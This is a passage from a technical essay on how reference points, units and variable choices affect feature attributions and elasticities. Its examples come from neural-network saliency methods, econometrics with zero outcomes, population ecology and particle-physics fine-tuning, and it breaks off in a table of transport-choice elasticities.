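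The same difficulty arises in climate research. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a network on climate simulations to estimate the planet's average temperature from a map of one year's temperatures at 10,512 points. For a simulated 2022, the network's estimate was 15.4 °C. They first used integrated gradients with a map of zeros as the reference, for which the estimate was close to 0 °C. Most of the credit went to the zone between 55°S and 55°N, which they link to the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. They then used the average map for 1850–1880 as the reference, for which the estimate was 14.1 °C. This left only 1.3 °C to explain, and regions such as eastern Asia and the Himalayas stood out, although the Himalayas had mattered little with the map of zeros.

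Both results are correct, but using the Celsius scale means comparing the Earth with a planet that is at the freezing point of water everywhere, and few people want to know why the Earth is warmer than that.

### Two networks with the same predictions

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested the effect of moving the zero point of the input scale, using a network that classified handwritten digits. The network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and received pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then built a second network that took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black was −1 and white was 0.

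The second network differed from the first only in the biases of its first layer. A unit that computes $w\cdot x + b$ from the original image $x$ would compute $w\cdot x + w\cdot m + b$ from the shifted image $x + m$. Replacing $b$ with $b - w\cdot m$ in the second network cancels the shift, so all activations from the first layer onward are the same in both networks. Both classified 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly.

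Since the networks make identical predictions from the same pictures, Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should produce the same map for both. They call this requirement input invariance. They also tried a shift that varied from pixel to pixel in a checkerboard pattern.

| Method | 1 subtracted from every pixel | Checkerboard added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | same map | same map |
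| Gradient times input | different | different |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | different | different |
| Integrated gradients, reference of zeros | different | different |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | same map | different |
| PatternAttribution | same map | same map |

PatternAttribution derives its reference from how the pixels vary together in the data, which a constant shift doesn't change. Gradient times input failed because the shift changes the input and therefore the product. In the second network, the fully white parts of a digit have the value zero, so the method assigns them an attribution of zero. Integrated gradients failed with an all-zero reference because that reference is a black image for the first network and a white one for the second.

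With some algebra, the shift can produce almost any map. To make gradient times input equal a chosen picture $s$, solve $(x_i + m_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i = s_i$ for the shift:

$$m_i = \frac{s_i}{\partial f/\partial x_i} - x_i.$$

Kindermans and colleagues chose a drawing of a cat and limited each pixel's shift to 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the explanation of the digit for gradient times input and for integrated gradients with either reference. The cat is easy to notice, but they warn that a similar manipulation of a language or audio model would be much harder to spot.

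The evidence against gradient times input is strong, but the evidence against integrated gradients is weaker because the failure came from the rule for choosing the reference. The black reference was an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the data. That value changes with a uniform shift, but a single value cannot match a shift that varies across pixels, such as an added checkerboard or cat image. Adding the same checkerboard to the black image would have left the attributions unchanged, because integrated gradients have affine scale invariance.

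The first experiment had no independent standard for judging which map was right. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) provided one in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. They generated images containing the outlines of circles and squares and trained a network to decide which shape covered more pixels. The outlines' pixels had the value 1 and the background 0, so a good map for the class "circles" should give the circles positive credit, the squares negative credit and the background none. Gradient times input matched the correct map fairly well, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6.

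They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and corrected the biases. Gradient times input, most versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with a reference of zeros now highlighted only the edges of the outlines and gave the outlines themselves nothing. The maps were very similar for a network trained from scratch on the shifted images, so editing the biases by hand didn't cause the failure. Mamalakis and colleagues compare the shift to converting kelvin to Celsius, or to replacing raw measurements with deviations from an average, both routine in the earth sciences.

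### Black pixels

A network can rely on a pixel because the pixel is black. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value zero, gradient times input will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, tested this with 4,000 photographs. They put a black square on half of them and trained a network to detect it, which it did with 99.8 per cent accuracy. The squares were the only useful information in the images, but Rectified Gradients, which filters the gradient and then multiplies it by the pixel values, gave every pixel inside the squares a score of exactly zero. When Brocki and Chung left out the multiplication, the map highlighted the squares.

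Coding the pixels differently only changes which shade the method suppresses. Many image networks receive values from −0.5 to 0.5, so zero is a medium grey. Brocki and Chung found that, in photographs of great grey owls, the method suppressed the grey parts of the birds.

An input equal to the reference point also gets no credit. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) advises against a black reference for photographs of skin, because black is strongly associated with melanoma and a dark lesion would get almost no credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. With a reference of zeros, integrated gradients attribute none of the predicted danger to blood sugar.

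Setting each pixel's reference to the value furthest from its actual value would remove the blind spot. But this reference contains a lot of information about the image, so it can't represent missing information. Averaging over many references, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) proposes, also avoids singling out one colour.

### Counts, prices and absent words

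Defenders of zero reply that an input with nothing in it should get no credit. In the original images of circles and squares, the zeros were empty background, so giving them no credit was correct. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly defend the black image as a valid input for an object recognition network and one that people see as the absence of a signal. This reasoning is convincing for bright shapes on an empty background, but not for the black ball.

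The reply is stronger for counts and prices. A price of zero means that the buyer pays nothing, whatever the currency, so Marshall's elasticity of the demand for tea has no problem with the zero point. The number of times a word occurs in an email also has a true zero. Suppose a spam filter computes

score = 1 + 3·(occurrences of "prize") − 2·(occurrences of "meeting").

An email with "prize" twice and no "meeting" scores 7. Gradient times input gives 6 points to "prize" and 0 to "meeting", which sensibly describes what the words in the email contributed. But if a typical email contains "meeting" once, its absence raised the score by 2. The analyst can include that effect only by using a typical email as the reference. A true zero makes the comparison with an empty email meaningful, but other comparisons may be more useful.

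Language models receive embeddings instead of counts, and it is less clear that zero in an embedding means none. Sundararajan and colleagues report that an all-zero embedding works well as a reference for text. But one could add the same list of numbers to every embedding and correct for it in the next step of the calculation, as Kindermans and colleagues did with pixels. This would change the attributions without changing the predictions. For the embedding (3, 1) and the gradient (2, −1), the products of matching entries sum to 5. After adding 1 to both entries of the embedding, they sum to 6. Linear changes of coordinates preserve this sum, but a shift is not linear.

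### What standardising does to the measure

Researchers often standardise the inputs before training, which moves zero to the average. If an input has the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, the rewritten model $g$ receives $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$, and its derivative is $\sigma$ times the original one. Multiplying this by the standardised input gives

$$z\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\cdot\sigma\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = (x-\mu)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}. \quad\blacksquare$$

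On a standardised network, software for "gradient times input" computes the gradient times the input's distance from its mean. This is a different measure, the one-step difference from a reference point, with the average input as the reference.

Suppose the average flat in the dataset has 80 square metres and 3 rooms. For the flat of 100 square metres and 4 rooms, the two calculations give:

| Inputs | Credit for area | Credit for rooms | Sum |
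|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200,000 euros | 20,000 euros | 220,000 euros |
| Standardised | 40,000 euros | 5,000 euros | 45,000 euros |

The second sum is this flat's price minus the 225,000 euros the model predicts for the average flat. A flat of 80 square metres would get no credit for its area, and a smaller one would get negative credit.

Elasticities change even more if the output is also standardised. Applied to the standardised numbers, the formula gives 40/45 = 0.89 for area instead of 0.741. This is area's share of the difference from the average price, and it no longer describes the response to one per cent more area. For a flat with exactly the average price, the formula divides by zero.

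Like other differences from a reference point, the new measure does not depend on the original scale's unit or zero point, but it does depend on the dataset. Higgs and colleagues think values near the mean should get little credit, because ordinary conditions do little to distinguish one prediction from another. The average state may never occur, but zero in the original coordinates can be just as unrealistic. In the simple convection model they study, the state with all three variables at zero is an equilibrium that the system never reaches.

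Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated the effect of such choices. They generated data from formulas that add up the contributions of 12 features, then trained networks on the data with no preprocessing, with division by the largest absolute value, and with standardisation. For each feature, they measured the correlation between its attributions and its true contributions over 1,000 test cases, and they repeated the whole process 200 times.

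Without standardisation, methods with a reference of zero performed worse and less consistently as the formulas became less linear. Using the mean as the reference fixed this for methods that allowed it. With standardisation, most methods agreed, apart from plain gradients and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Koenen and Wright conclude that different references cause most of the disagreement between methods. Their data had no correlated features or interactions, so the methods may disagree more on real data.

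In a linear model, the choice of zero can't affect such a correlation, because changing a feature's attributions from $\beta x$ to $\beta(x-\mu)$ shifts them all by the same constant. But that constant can change how features rank within one prediction.

### Outputs without a fixed zero

The elasticity also divides by the output, so it depends on the output's zero too. A classifier's scores are an extreme case, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies with the input. For example, adding five times a corner pixel's brightness to every score raises each score's derivative with respect to that pixel by 5 but doesn't change the pixel's effect on the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this kind of change with VGG19, a well-known image classifier. Even the plain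 gradient is unreliable for such outputs, and the remedy is to differentiate the probabilities or the difference between two scores.

### Logarithms of zero

Earnings, hours worked and sales do have a true zero, but no percentage describes a change from zero to a positive amount, and zero has no logarithm. Economists who want percentage effects therefore often replace $\log Y$ with $\log(1+Y)$ or with the inverse hyperbolic sine, $\log(Y+\sqrt{1+Y^2})$. Both are defined at zero and grow like the logarithm for large $Y$.

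Chen and Roth (2023), in *Logs with zeros*, prove that these substitutes don't measure percentages. Their theorem covers every continuous, increasing function that behaves like the logarithm for large values. If a treatment changes the share of people whose outcome is zero, then changing the unit of $Y$ can give the average effect any size whatsoever. (The average logarithm of the positive outcomes must also be finite.)

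A training programme shows how this happens. Without it, half the participants would earn nothing and half would earn 1,000 euros a month. With it, 60 per cent earn 1,000 euros. If $a$ is the number of new units in one euro, the average effect on $\log(1+Y)$ is

$$0.1\cdot\log(1+1000a).$$

| Unit of earnings | Effect on the average of log(1 + Y) |
|---|---|
| thousand euros | 0.07 |
| euro | 0.69 |
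| cent | 1.15 |

As $a$ grows from zero, the expression rises continuously from zero without limit, so it takes every positive value. Average earnings rise from 500 to 600 euros, or 20 per cent, but a careless reader might report an effect of 7, 69 or 115 per cent.

The general proof separates two groups. For people who earn something with or without the programme, the effect approaches $\log(Y_1/Y_0)$ as $a$ grows, where $Y_1$ is their earnings with the programme and $Y_0$ their earnings without it, so the unit cancels. For people who go from zero to positive earnings, the effect is close to $\log a + \log Y_1$, which grows with $a$. Multiplying earnings by a large $a$ therefore changes the average effect by about $\log a$ times the programme's effect on the share of people with positive earnings.

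To see whether this matters in practice, Chen and Roth searched the *American Economic Review* for papers since 2018 that used the inverse hyperbolic sine. They found 17, of which 10 interpreted the results as percentages or elasticities. For the 10 of the 17 with suitable public data, they re-ran the analysis with the outcome multiplied by 100, as if converting dollars to cents. The estimate changed by more than 100 per cent in five papers. It changed by less than 10 per cent in only three, and in those the treatment had almost no effect on the share of zeros. In Carranza and colleagues' experiment with South African job seekers, the estimate rose from 0.201 to 0.453. The treatment had raised the share of non-zero outcomes by 5.5 percentage points, and 0.055 times $\log 100$ is 0.253, almost exactly the increase.

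Choosing a different function can't solve the problem. Chen and Roth also prove a trilemma: when outcomes can be zero, no measure of a treatment's effect has all three of these properties.

- It is an average of effects on individuals.
- It does not depend on the unit.
- Researchers can calculate it from the distribution of outcomes with the treatment and the distribution without it.

The third property matters because an experiment observes each person with or without the treatment, never both. If all outcomes are positive, the average difference in logarithms is essentially the only measure with all three properties. But the logarithm falls without limit as the outcome approaches zero, so it has no finite value at zero.

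Researchers can choose which property to give up. They can report the 20 per cent rise in average earnings, which has no unit and is easy to calculate but isn't an average of individual percentages. They can state how much a move from zero to one unit is worth compared with a percentage rise, and accept that the answer depends on the unit. Or they can estimate the average difference in logarithms only for people who would earn something either way. Nobody can identify these people with certainty, so the result is usually a range instead of a single number.

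### Adding a small constant

Some researchers use $\log(c+Y)$ with a very small $c$, hoping to disturb the data as little as possible. But choosing $c$ is the same as choosing a unit, because

$$\log(1+aY) = \log a + \log\!\left(\tfrac{1}{a}+Y\right),$$

and $\log a$ cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. With earnings in euros, adding 0.01 gives the same effect as measuring in cents and adding 1, which is 1.15. Adding a millionth of a euro gives 2.07. A smaller constant makes the result depend more on how many people leave zero, and less on how much the others earn.

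Adding a constant $c$ to an input $x$ moves its zero point. The derivative of the output $f$ with respect to $\log(x+c)$ is $(x+c)\,\partial f/\partial x$. For the flat without a balcony, in a model that adds 1,000 euros per square metre of balcony, this derivative is 1,000 euros if $c$ is one square metre and 93 euros if $c$ is one square foot. The result therefore depends on the choice of constant as much as on the flat.

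Programmers sometimes add a constant to the denominator of an elasticity to avoid dividing by zero, but this has the same defect. The kiosk's formula predicts no sales at −50 °C, where gradient times input is −100. With a constant of 1 the "elasticity" is −100, and with 0.01 it is −10,000. For such predictions, it is better to report the gradient or gradient times input and say that the elasticity does not exist.

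### Whether doubling makes sense

A percentage change in a quantity is meaningful only if doubling it is meaningful. One flat can have twice the area of another or cost twice as much, whatever the unit. Doubling a temperature gives a different result on each scale. The same temperature is 20 °C, 68 °F or 293.15 K, but doubling these numbers gives 40 °C, about 58 °C and about 313 °C respectively. An elasticity for a building's year of construction is just as arbitrary, but one for its age is meaningful because age can double.

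Kelvin is a ratio scale, but it isn't suitable for every purpose. If the temperature of a gas in a sealed tank doubles in kelvin, its pressure roughly doubles too, so an elasticity of 1 describes the gas usefully. For the kiosk, doubling the temperature in kelvin means 313 °C, at which the formula predicts sales of 726 drinks. The elasticity of 4.19 is arithmetically correct, but drink sellers don't think of changes in the weather as percentages of the temperature above absolute zero.

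Sometimes a different variable has a zero that suits the problem. The heat a house loses through its walls is roughly proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. Doubling that difference from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius roughly doubles the loss, so the elasticity with respect to the difference is about 1, whether the temperatures are measured in Celsius, Fahrenheit or kelvin.

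## Whether one per cent of one feature compares with one per cent of another

The area of a flat and its number of rooms both have a true zero, so their elasticities, 0.741 and 0.074, depend on neither the unit nor the zero point. A one per cent increase means one extra square metre of area or 0.04 of an extra room, and a flat cannot gain a fraction of a room. The tenfold difference in elasticity therefore does not show that area matters ten times as much. Critics of elasticities accept that the units cancel, but object that the changes being compared can still be unlike.

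### Diameter or cross-section

An elasticity depends on the form in which the analyst enters a quantity. If $u = x^2$ replaces $x$, one per cent more $u$ is only about half a per cent more $x$, so the elasticity halves. For any smooth, invertible change of variable, the chain rule gives

$$E_u = \frac{\partial \log y}{\partial \log u} = E_x \Big/ \frac{d\log u}{d\log x}.$$

The divisor is the elasticity of the new variable with respect to the old one. It is 1 for a change of unit, $u = cx$, which is why units cancel. For $u = x^n$ it is $n$.

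Replacing a feature with a power of itself can reverse a ranking. In very turbulent flow, the velocity of liquid in a pipe has an elasticity of 0.69 with respect to the diameter and 0.5 with respect to the pressure gradient, so the diameter ranks first. If the diameter is replaced by the pipe's cross-sectional area, which is proportional to the square of the diameter, the elasticity for area is about 0.35 and the pressure gradient ranks first. Diameter and area both have a true zero, so the reversal doesn't come from an arbitrary zero point.

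### Survival or mortality

Ecologists met a more severe form of this problem. Their population models combine vital rates, such as the yearly survival of adults and the number of young per female, into a growth rate $\lambda$, the factor by which the population is multiplied each year. Conservation workers use elasticities of $\lambda$ to decide which vital rate to try to improve.

Suppose that adult survival is 0.95 and the elasticity of $\lambda$ with respect to it is 0.9. The same model could contain mortality, $m = 1 - s$, instead of survival $s$. The elasticity for mortality is

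$$E_m = -\frac{1-s}{s}\,E_s = -\frac{0.05}{0.95}\cdot 0.9 = -0.047.$$

If the number of young has an elasticity of 0.1, adult survival seems nine times as important as the number of young, but adult mortality seems only half as important. Of 1,000 adults, 950 survive the year and 50 die. Raising survival by one per cent therefore saves 9.5 animals, nearly a fifth of those that would have died, while lowering mortality by one per cent saves half an animal.

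Link and Doherty (2002), in *Scaling in sensitivity analysis*, concluded that elasticities lead to inconsistencies in evaluating demographic rates. They proposed a criterion for choosing the scale of each rate and applied it to killer whale data.

Papers have continued to use both survival and mortality. *Climatic Variability Threatens Population Growth and Persistence of a Declining Grassland Songbird* (2025) calculates elasticities for survival, on the grounds that they make rates with different units comparable. *Predicted effects of landscape change, sea level rise, and habitat management* (2018), on a Hawaiian waterbird, instead changes mortality by 10 per cent. A reader comparing the two sets of results could easily think that survival mattered far less to the waterbird. There can be a practical reason to use mortality. Doak, Morris and colleagues (2005) note in *Correctly Estimating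 How Environmental Stochasticity Influences Fitness and Population Growth* that models for wildlife management often include the probability of death from a particular cause.

Some scales treat survival and mortality alike. The logit, $\log\big(s/(1-s)\big)$, only changes sign when mortality replaces survival, so the derivative of $\log\lambda$ with respect to it is $(1-s)E_s = 0.045$ for survival and −0.045 for mortality. The spread-scaled gradient also only changes sign, because survival and mortality have the same standard deviation. The logit makes the results for survival and mortality consistent, but it doesn't determine how large a step in the logit of survival is comparable to one per cent more young.

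### The two probabilities of a classifier

The same difficulty arises when the output is a probability, such as the probability $p$ that an email is spam. The elasticity of $1-p$ is $-p/(1-p)$ times the elasticity of $p$. At $p = 0.99$ that factor is −99, so a confident classifier's elasticities for its two classes differ greatly.

Within one email, the factor is the same for every feature, so the order of the features stays the same. Comparisons between emails are less safe. Here are two emails for which the odds of spam, $p/(1-p)$, respond equally to the number of links:

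| Probability of spam | Elasticity of "spam" | Elasticity of "not spam" | Elasticity of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.03 | −2.97 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | −1.50 | 3 |

The links matter fifty times as much in the second email as in the first if we judge by the probability of spam, but only half as much if we judge by the probability of a legitimate email.

### Fine-tuning in particle physics

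Particle physicists have used an elasticity to judge whether a theory is believable, and they have argued about it for more than thirty years. The background is a puzzle about why the Z and Higgs bosons are so light. The Z boson, which carries the weak nuclear force, has a mass of about 91 GeV, the energy unit in which physicists state masses. A proton's mass is about 1 GeV, and the Planck scale, at which gravity becomes as strong as the other forces, is about $10^{19}$ GeV. In the standard model, the established theory of particles, quantum effects push the Higgs mass, and with it the Z mass, towards the highest scale in the theory. The masses stay small only if huge contributions cancel to many digits.

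Supersymmetry is a proposed extension in which every known particle has a partner, and the partners' contributions provide the cancellation automatically. Experiments have found no partners, so they must be heavier than the known particles, and the heavier they are, the more exactly the theory's remaining parameters have to balance. Barbieri and Giudice proposed in 1988 to measure this by the elasticity of the squared Z mass with respect to each parameter $a$:

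$$c = \left|\frac{a}{M_Z^2}\,\frac{\partial M_Z^2}{\partial a}\right|.$$

They considered a theory natural if $c$ stayed below 10 and derived upper limits on the partners' masses from this threshold. Physicists used such limits to judge where colliders should find the partners.

The measure detects delicate cancellations. Anderson and Castaño (1995), in *Measures of Fine Tuning*, consider a particle whose squared mass is $g^2\Lambda_1^2 - \Lambda_2^2$, where $g$ is a coupling, a number that sets the strength of a force, and the two $\Lambda$s are very large masses. The elasticity with respect to $g$ is $2g^2\Lambda_1^2$ divided by the squared mass. If the two terms are 1,000 and 999, the elasticity is 2,000. But whether a parameter exceeds the threshold of 10 depends on how the physicist writes the quantities. The elasticity of the Z mass is half that of its square, so a parameter that scores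 16 by Barbieri and Giudice's formula would score 8, below the threshold, if the physicist used the mass instead.

Anderson and Castaño's main objection concerns the proton. Its mass depends on the coupling $g$ of the strong nuclear force at the Planck scale, and they put the elasticity at roughly 100 or more, ten times the threshold. Yet physicists regard the proton's lightness as well explained. In a simple approximation,

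$$M = \mu_0\, e^{-1/(b\alpha)},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the Planck scale, $\alpha$ is proportional to $g^2$, and $b$ is a constant. The elasticity with respect to $\alpha$ is $1/(b\alpha)$, which equals $\log(\mu_0/M)$, or about 44. With respect to $g$ it is twice that, so a $g$ one per cent larger would make the proton about 2.4 times as heavy. But there are no large terms to cancel. The exponential makes the mass very small for a wide range of couplings, and the mass would be highly sensitive to $g$ whatever its value.

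They concluded that the formula measures sensitivity, and that sensitivity counts as fine-tuning only when it is unusually high. Their remedy is to divide by an average over the values the parameter might have had:

$$\gamma = \frac{c}{\bar c}, \qquad \frac{1}{\bar c} = \text{the average of } \frac{1}{c} \text{ over the range of } a.$$

For the proton, $1/c$ is proportional to $g^2$. If the actual coupling is 0.5 and the range runs from 0.1 to 1, $\gamma$ is about 1.5, so the proton is no longer fine-tuned. For the particle with the cancelling terms, the average sensitivity is close to 1 and $\gamma$ stays large. Applying the remedy to supersymmetry made the theory look less fine-tuned than before and allowed the partners to be heavier.

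The weakness of $\gamma$ is that it depends on the chosen range. If the range runs from 0.1 to 3, $\gamma$ for the proton is about 12, above the old threshold. Anderson and Castaño acknowledge that a physicist has to choose both the range and how likely each value in it is. They show that every measure of fine-tuning contains such a choice, which is also the best defence of the original measure. Suppose that $a$ is equally likely to fall in any two ranges that span the same percentage. A narrow band of a given percentage around the observed Z mass then corresponds to a band in $a$ that is narrower by the factor $c$, so the probability of landing in it is proportional to $1/c$. On that assumption, a large elasticity means that the observed value was unlikely.

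### What the 2026 papers add

Halverson, Harvey and Nee (2026), in *Naturalness and Fisher Information*, generalise the elasticity to several parameters and several measured quantities. Fisher information describes how easily someone could tell from data that a parameter had changed slightly. They put a bell curve of width $\sigma$ around each prediction, calculate the Fisher information for the parameters, and multiply by $\sigma^2$. The result is

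$$F = J^{\top}J,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the predictions with respect to the parameters. The multiplication removes $\sigma$, so a theory doesn't count as fine-tuned merely because somebody has measured a quantity very precisely. The measure of fine-tuning is the set of non-zero eigenvalues of this matrix. With one parameter and one prediction, both in logarithms, it is the square of Barbieri and Giudice's elasticity.

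The matrix shows which combinations of parameters have to balance. In one example, a light particle's squared mass is proportional to $\gamma - \kappa$, the difference between two parameters. If the difference is 0.001, raising one parameter and lowering the other changes the mass sharply, and the corresponding eigenvalue is about 500. Raising both equally leaves the mass unchanged. Two separate elasticities would both be large and would not show this.

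For the proton, Halverson and colleagues remove the apparent fine-tuning by using $\varphi = 1/(b\alpha)$ as the parameter. The logarithm of the mass is then a constant minus $\varphi$, and the measure is exactly 1 because they also stop taking the logarithm of the parameter. Taking the reciprocal of a parameter only changes the sign of its elasticity, so the elasticity with respect to $\varphi$ is still 44 in size. A step of 1 in $\varphi$, about 2.3 per cent of its value, changes the mass by a factor of about 2.7. They argue that $\varphi$ is the more fundamental variable, partly because it changes in proportion to the logarithm of the energy.

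Halverson and colleagues don't regard this dependence on the choice of variable as a flaw, because they think any judgement that a theory is fine-tuned, whatever formula it uses, presupposes variables whose natural values are around 1. The position is consistent, but it means that physicists can't settle a disagreement about the natural variables by computing $F$.

*What Naturalness Measures* (Profumo, 2026) draws a more critical conclusion from the same fact. Its example is a theory of dark matter in which the amount left over from the early universe depends on two particles of nearly equal mass. The elasticity is about 1.3 when the parameter is the relative mass difference, which makes the theory look natural, but about 48 when the parameters are the two masses. The arithmetic is like that for survival and mortality. If one particle is 3 per cent heavier than the other, making it one per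 cent heavier widens the gap by about a third.

Profumo grants that the measure is practical and that physicists can apply it uniformly to very different theories. But on this account the number shows how precisely a measurement determines a parameter, not how plausible the theory is. Astronomers know the amount of dark matter to about one per cent, so an elasticity of 48 means that this measurement fixes the parameter to about a fiftieth of one per cent, if the theory is right and the other parameters are known.

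A second example shows that sensitivity to a parameter does not indicate how probable the parameter's value is. The axion is a hypothetical particle, and in one scenario its abundance is roughly proportional to the square of an initial angle. The elasticity of the abundance with respect to the angle is therefore about 2 whether the angle is 1 or 0.003. But if all angles were equally likely, one as small as 0.003 would occur only about one time in a thousand.

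Profumo also proposes a property meant to survive a change of variable, the type of formula (a power law, a single exponential, or something steeper). A change of variable is admissible if the elasticity of the new variable with respect to the old one is finite and not zero near the observed value. An admissible change can turn an exponential into a power law, although Profumo argues that none can. For example, take $y = e^{-x}$ near $x = 44$ and let $u = e^x$. The elasticity of $u$ with respect to $x$ is 44, which is finite and not zero, but $y = 1/u$ is a power law with an elasticity of −1. The type of formula is fixed only once physicists agree on the basic variables, so this proposal needs the same prior choice as the others.

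### Per cent or standard deviation

The spread-scaled gradient replaces one per cent with a typical difference in the data, so it can give very different results from the elasticity. The period of a pendulum has an elasticity of 1/2 for length and −1/2 for gravity, which are equal in size. But gravity at sea level is only about half a per cent stronger at the poles than at the equator, so nearly all the variation in period among pendulums around the world comes from length. Gravity still matters if someone ships a pendulum clock from the equator to the pole, where it would gain nearly four minutes a day.

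Dolphins provide a case with real stakes. Manlik, McDonald and colleagues (2016), in *The relative importance of reproduction and survival*, simulated two populations in Western Australia. They first raised and lowered each vital rate by one per cent, and then by one standard deviation of its variation over time. For the population in Shark Bay, these are the differences in the yearly or multi-year growth rate $r$ between the high and the low setting:

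| Vital rate | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean | Effect of ±1 per cent | Effect of ±1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 16% | 0.0030 | 0.0507 |
| Calf survival | 5% | 0.0030 | 0.0143 |
| Juvenile survival | 1–3% | 0.0096 | 0.0210 |
| Adult survival | 1.6% | 0.0080 | 0.0130 |

Survival of juveniles and adults ranks first in the third column, while reproduction ranks first by a wide margin in the fourth, although both columns come from the same model. Multiplying the effect of a one per cent change by the standard deviation in per cent nearly reproduces the last column. For reproduction, 0.0030 × 16 = 0.048.

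The ranking by per cent also changes if adult survival is expressed as mortality. Adult mortality in Shark Bay is 9.7 per cent over three years, and changing it by one per cent of its value would alter the growth rate by only about 0.0009. On that scale, adult mortality ranks below reproduction even without using standard deviations.

Using standard deviations can reintroduce the choice of scale. For the second population, near the city of Bunbury, the researchers had only one three-year period of data, so they estimated the variability of survival from Shark Bay data. They assumed that the standard deviation was the same proportion of mortality in both places, which gives 0.58 percentage points for adults. Assuming the same proportion of survival would have given 1.49 percentage points. The choice doesn't affect the conclusion here, because reproduction has more than six times the effect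 of adult survival even with the larger figure.

The two measures may usually disagree for vital rates. Pfister examined 30 wild populations in 1998 and found no rate that both varied strongly and had a large effect on growth. One explanation is demographic buffering, the hypothesis that natural selection reduces variation in the rates that most affect growth. Another is that a proportion's average limits how much it can vary. A proportion with an average of 0.95 can't have a standard deviation above 0.22, whereas one with an average of 0.5 can reach 0.5. High survival rates tend to have large elasticities and little room to vary.

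Two later studies show that a claim about evolution can depend on which amounts of variation researchers treat as equal. McDonald, Franco and colleagues (2017), in *Divergent demographic strategies of plants in variable environments*, corrected for the link between the average and the variance and found no significant general tendency towards buffering in plants. Bjørkvoll, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic buffering of life histories*, found signs of buffering in Svalbard reindeer when they compared each rate's variation with the maximum possible on the ordinary scale, but none on the logit scale.

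### Choosing the size of the change

For small changes, the disagreement disappears once somebody states how much each input changes:

$$\frac{\Delta y}{y} \approx E_x\,\frac{\Delta x}{x} = \frac{1}{y}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,\Delta x.$$

A field team that follows 100 adults and estimates their survival at 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.022. That is 2.3 per cent of survival, and multiplying by the elasticity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 2.1 per cent in $\lambda$. The same error is 44 per cent of mortality, and multiplying by the elasticity of 0.047 again gives 2.1 per cent. The results agree because the elasticity for survival is 19 times larger than that for mortality, while the percentage error is 19 times smaller. The size of $\Delta x$ still has to be settled, and it depends on the question.

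If the question is what an intervention would achieve, $\Delta x$ is the change it can bring about. Adult survival in Bunbury is already 96 per cent over three years, so no intervention could raise it by more than about 4 per cent. Manlik and colleagues tested a larger set of changes by giving the Bunbury model the vital rates of Shark Bay. Substituting Shark Bay's reproductive rate reduced the probability of extinction within 300 years from 96 per cent to zero, while substituting its survival rates reduced it only to 90 per cent. This is stronger evidence for managers than either ranking, because another population has achieved the higher reproductive rate. It doesn't show that managers could raise Bunbury's reproductive rate that far, or what doing so would cost.

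If the question is what explains the differences in the data, $\Delta x$ is the standard deviation, but correlations matter too. When the inputs vary together, the variance of the output is approximately

$$\sum_i\sum_j \rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between inputs $i$ and $j$. Doak and colleagues applied this to desert tortoises. They calculated how more variability in each of 11 vital rates would affect long-term growth, first without and then with the correlations. Including them made some effects up to 97 times as large and reversed the sign of four. More variability in one rate can even help a population if it offsets variability in others. A ranking by standard deviation alone would miss this.

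If the question is how much measurement errors affect the prediction, $\Delta x$ is the error of each measurement. Caswell's *Perturbation analysis of nonlinear matrix population models* (2008) lists finding the parameters that researchers need to estimate most precisely as one use of sensitivities. Elasticities can be compared directly only when all the errors are similar percentages, as with rounding in a floating-point format. For example, if a surveyor measures the flat's area to within one per cent, that error makes the predicted price uncertain by 2,000 euros, while the number of rooms adds no uncertainty because it can be counted exactly.

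## What sensitivities measured in trained networks show

All the measures so far rely on the derivative being correct. In the price formula, anyone can check this by reading off the 2 and the 5. But a trained network's derivative depends on how the training went, and multiplying it by an input or a standard deviation cannot correct an error in it.

### One survey, a hundred trainings

Transport researchers were early to measure elasticities in trained networks, because they use elasticities to judge what a toll or a subsidy would do. The fullest early test was *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, which used a July 2017 survey in Singapore. Respondents chose between walking, public transport, ride-hailing, driving and a self-driving car in hypothetical situations with different costs and travel times. The survey produced 8,418 choices, with 25 variables for each.

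The researchers tried 100 network designs and kept the most accurate, which had five hidden layers. They then trained this design another 100 times on the same 5,050 choices, so the runs differed only in random factors such as the starting weights. On average, these networks were about 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a multinomial logit at predicting choices.

For each network, they calculated the elasticity of each mode's probability with respect to its own costs and times. These are six of the 14 results:

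| Variable | Mode | Average elasticity | Standard deviation over trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking time | Walking | −5.3 | 6.9 |
| Fare | Public transport | −4.3 | 9.6 |
| Cost | Ride-hailing | −4.5 | 8.9 |
| Cost | Driving | −1.9 | 5.0 |
| Walk to and from the car | Driving | −0.4 | 3.8 |
| Cost | Self-driving car | −4.3 | 7.6 |

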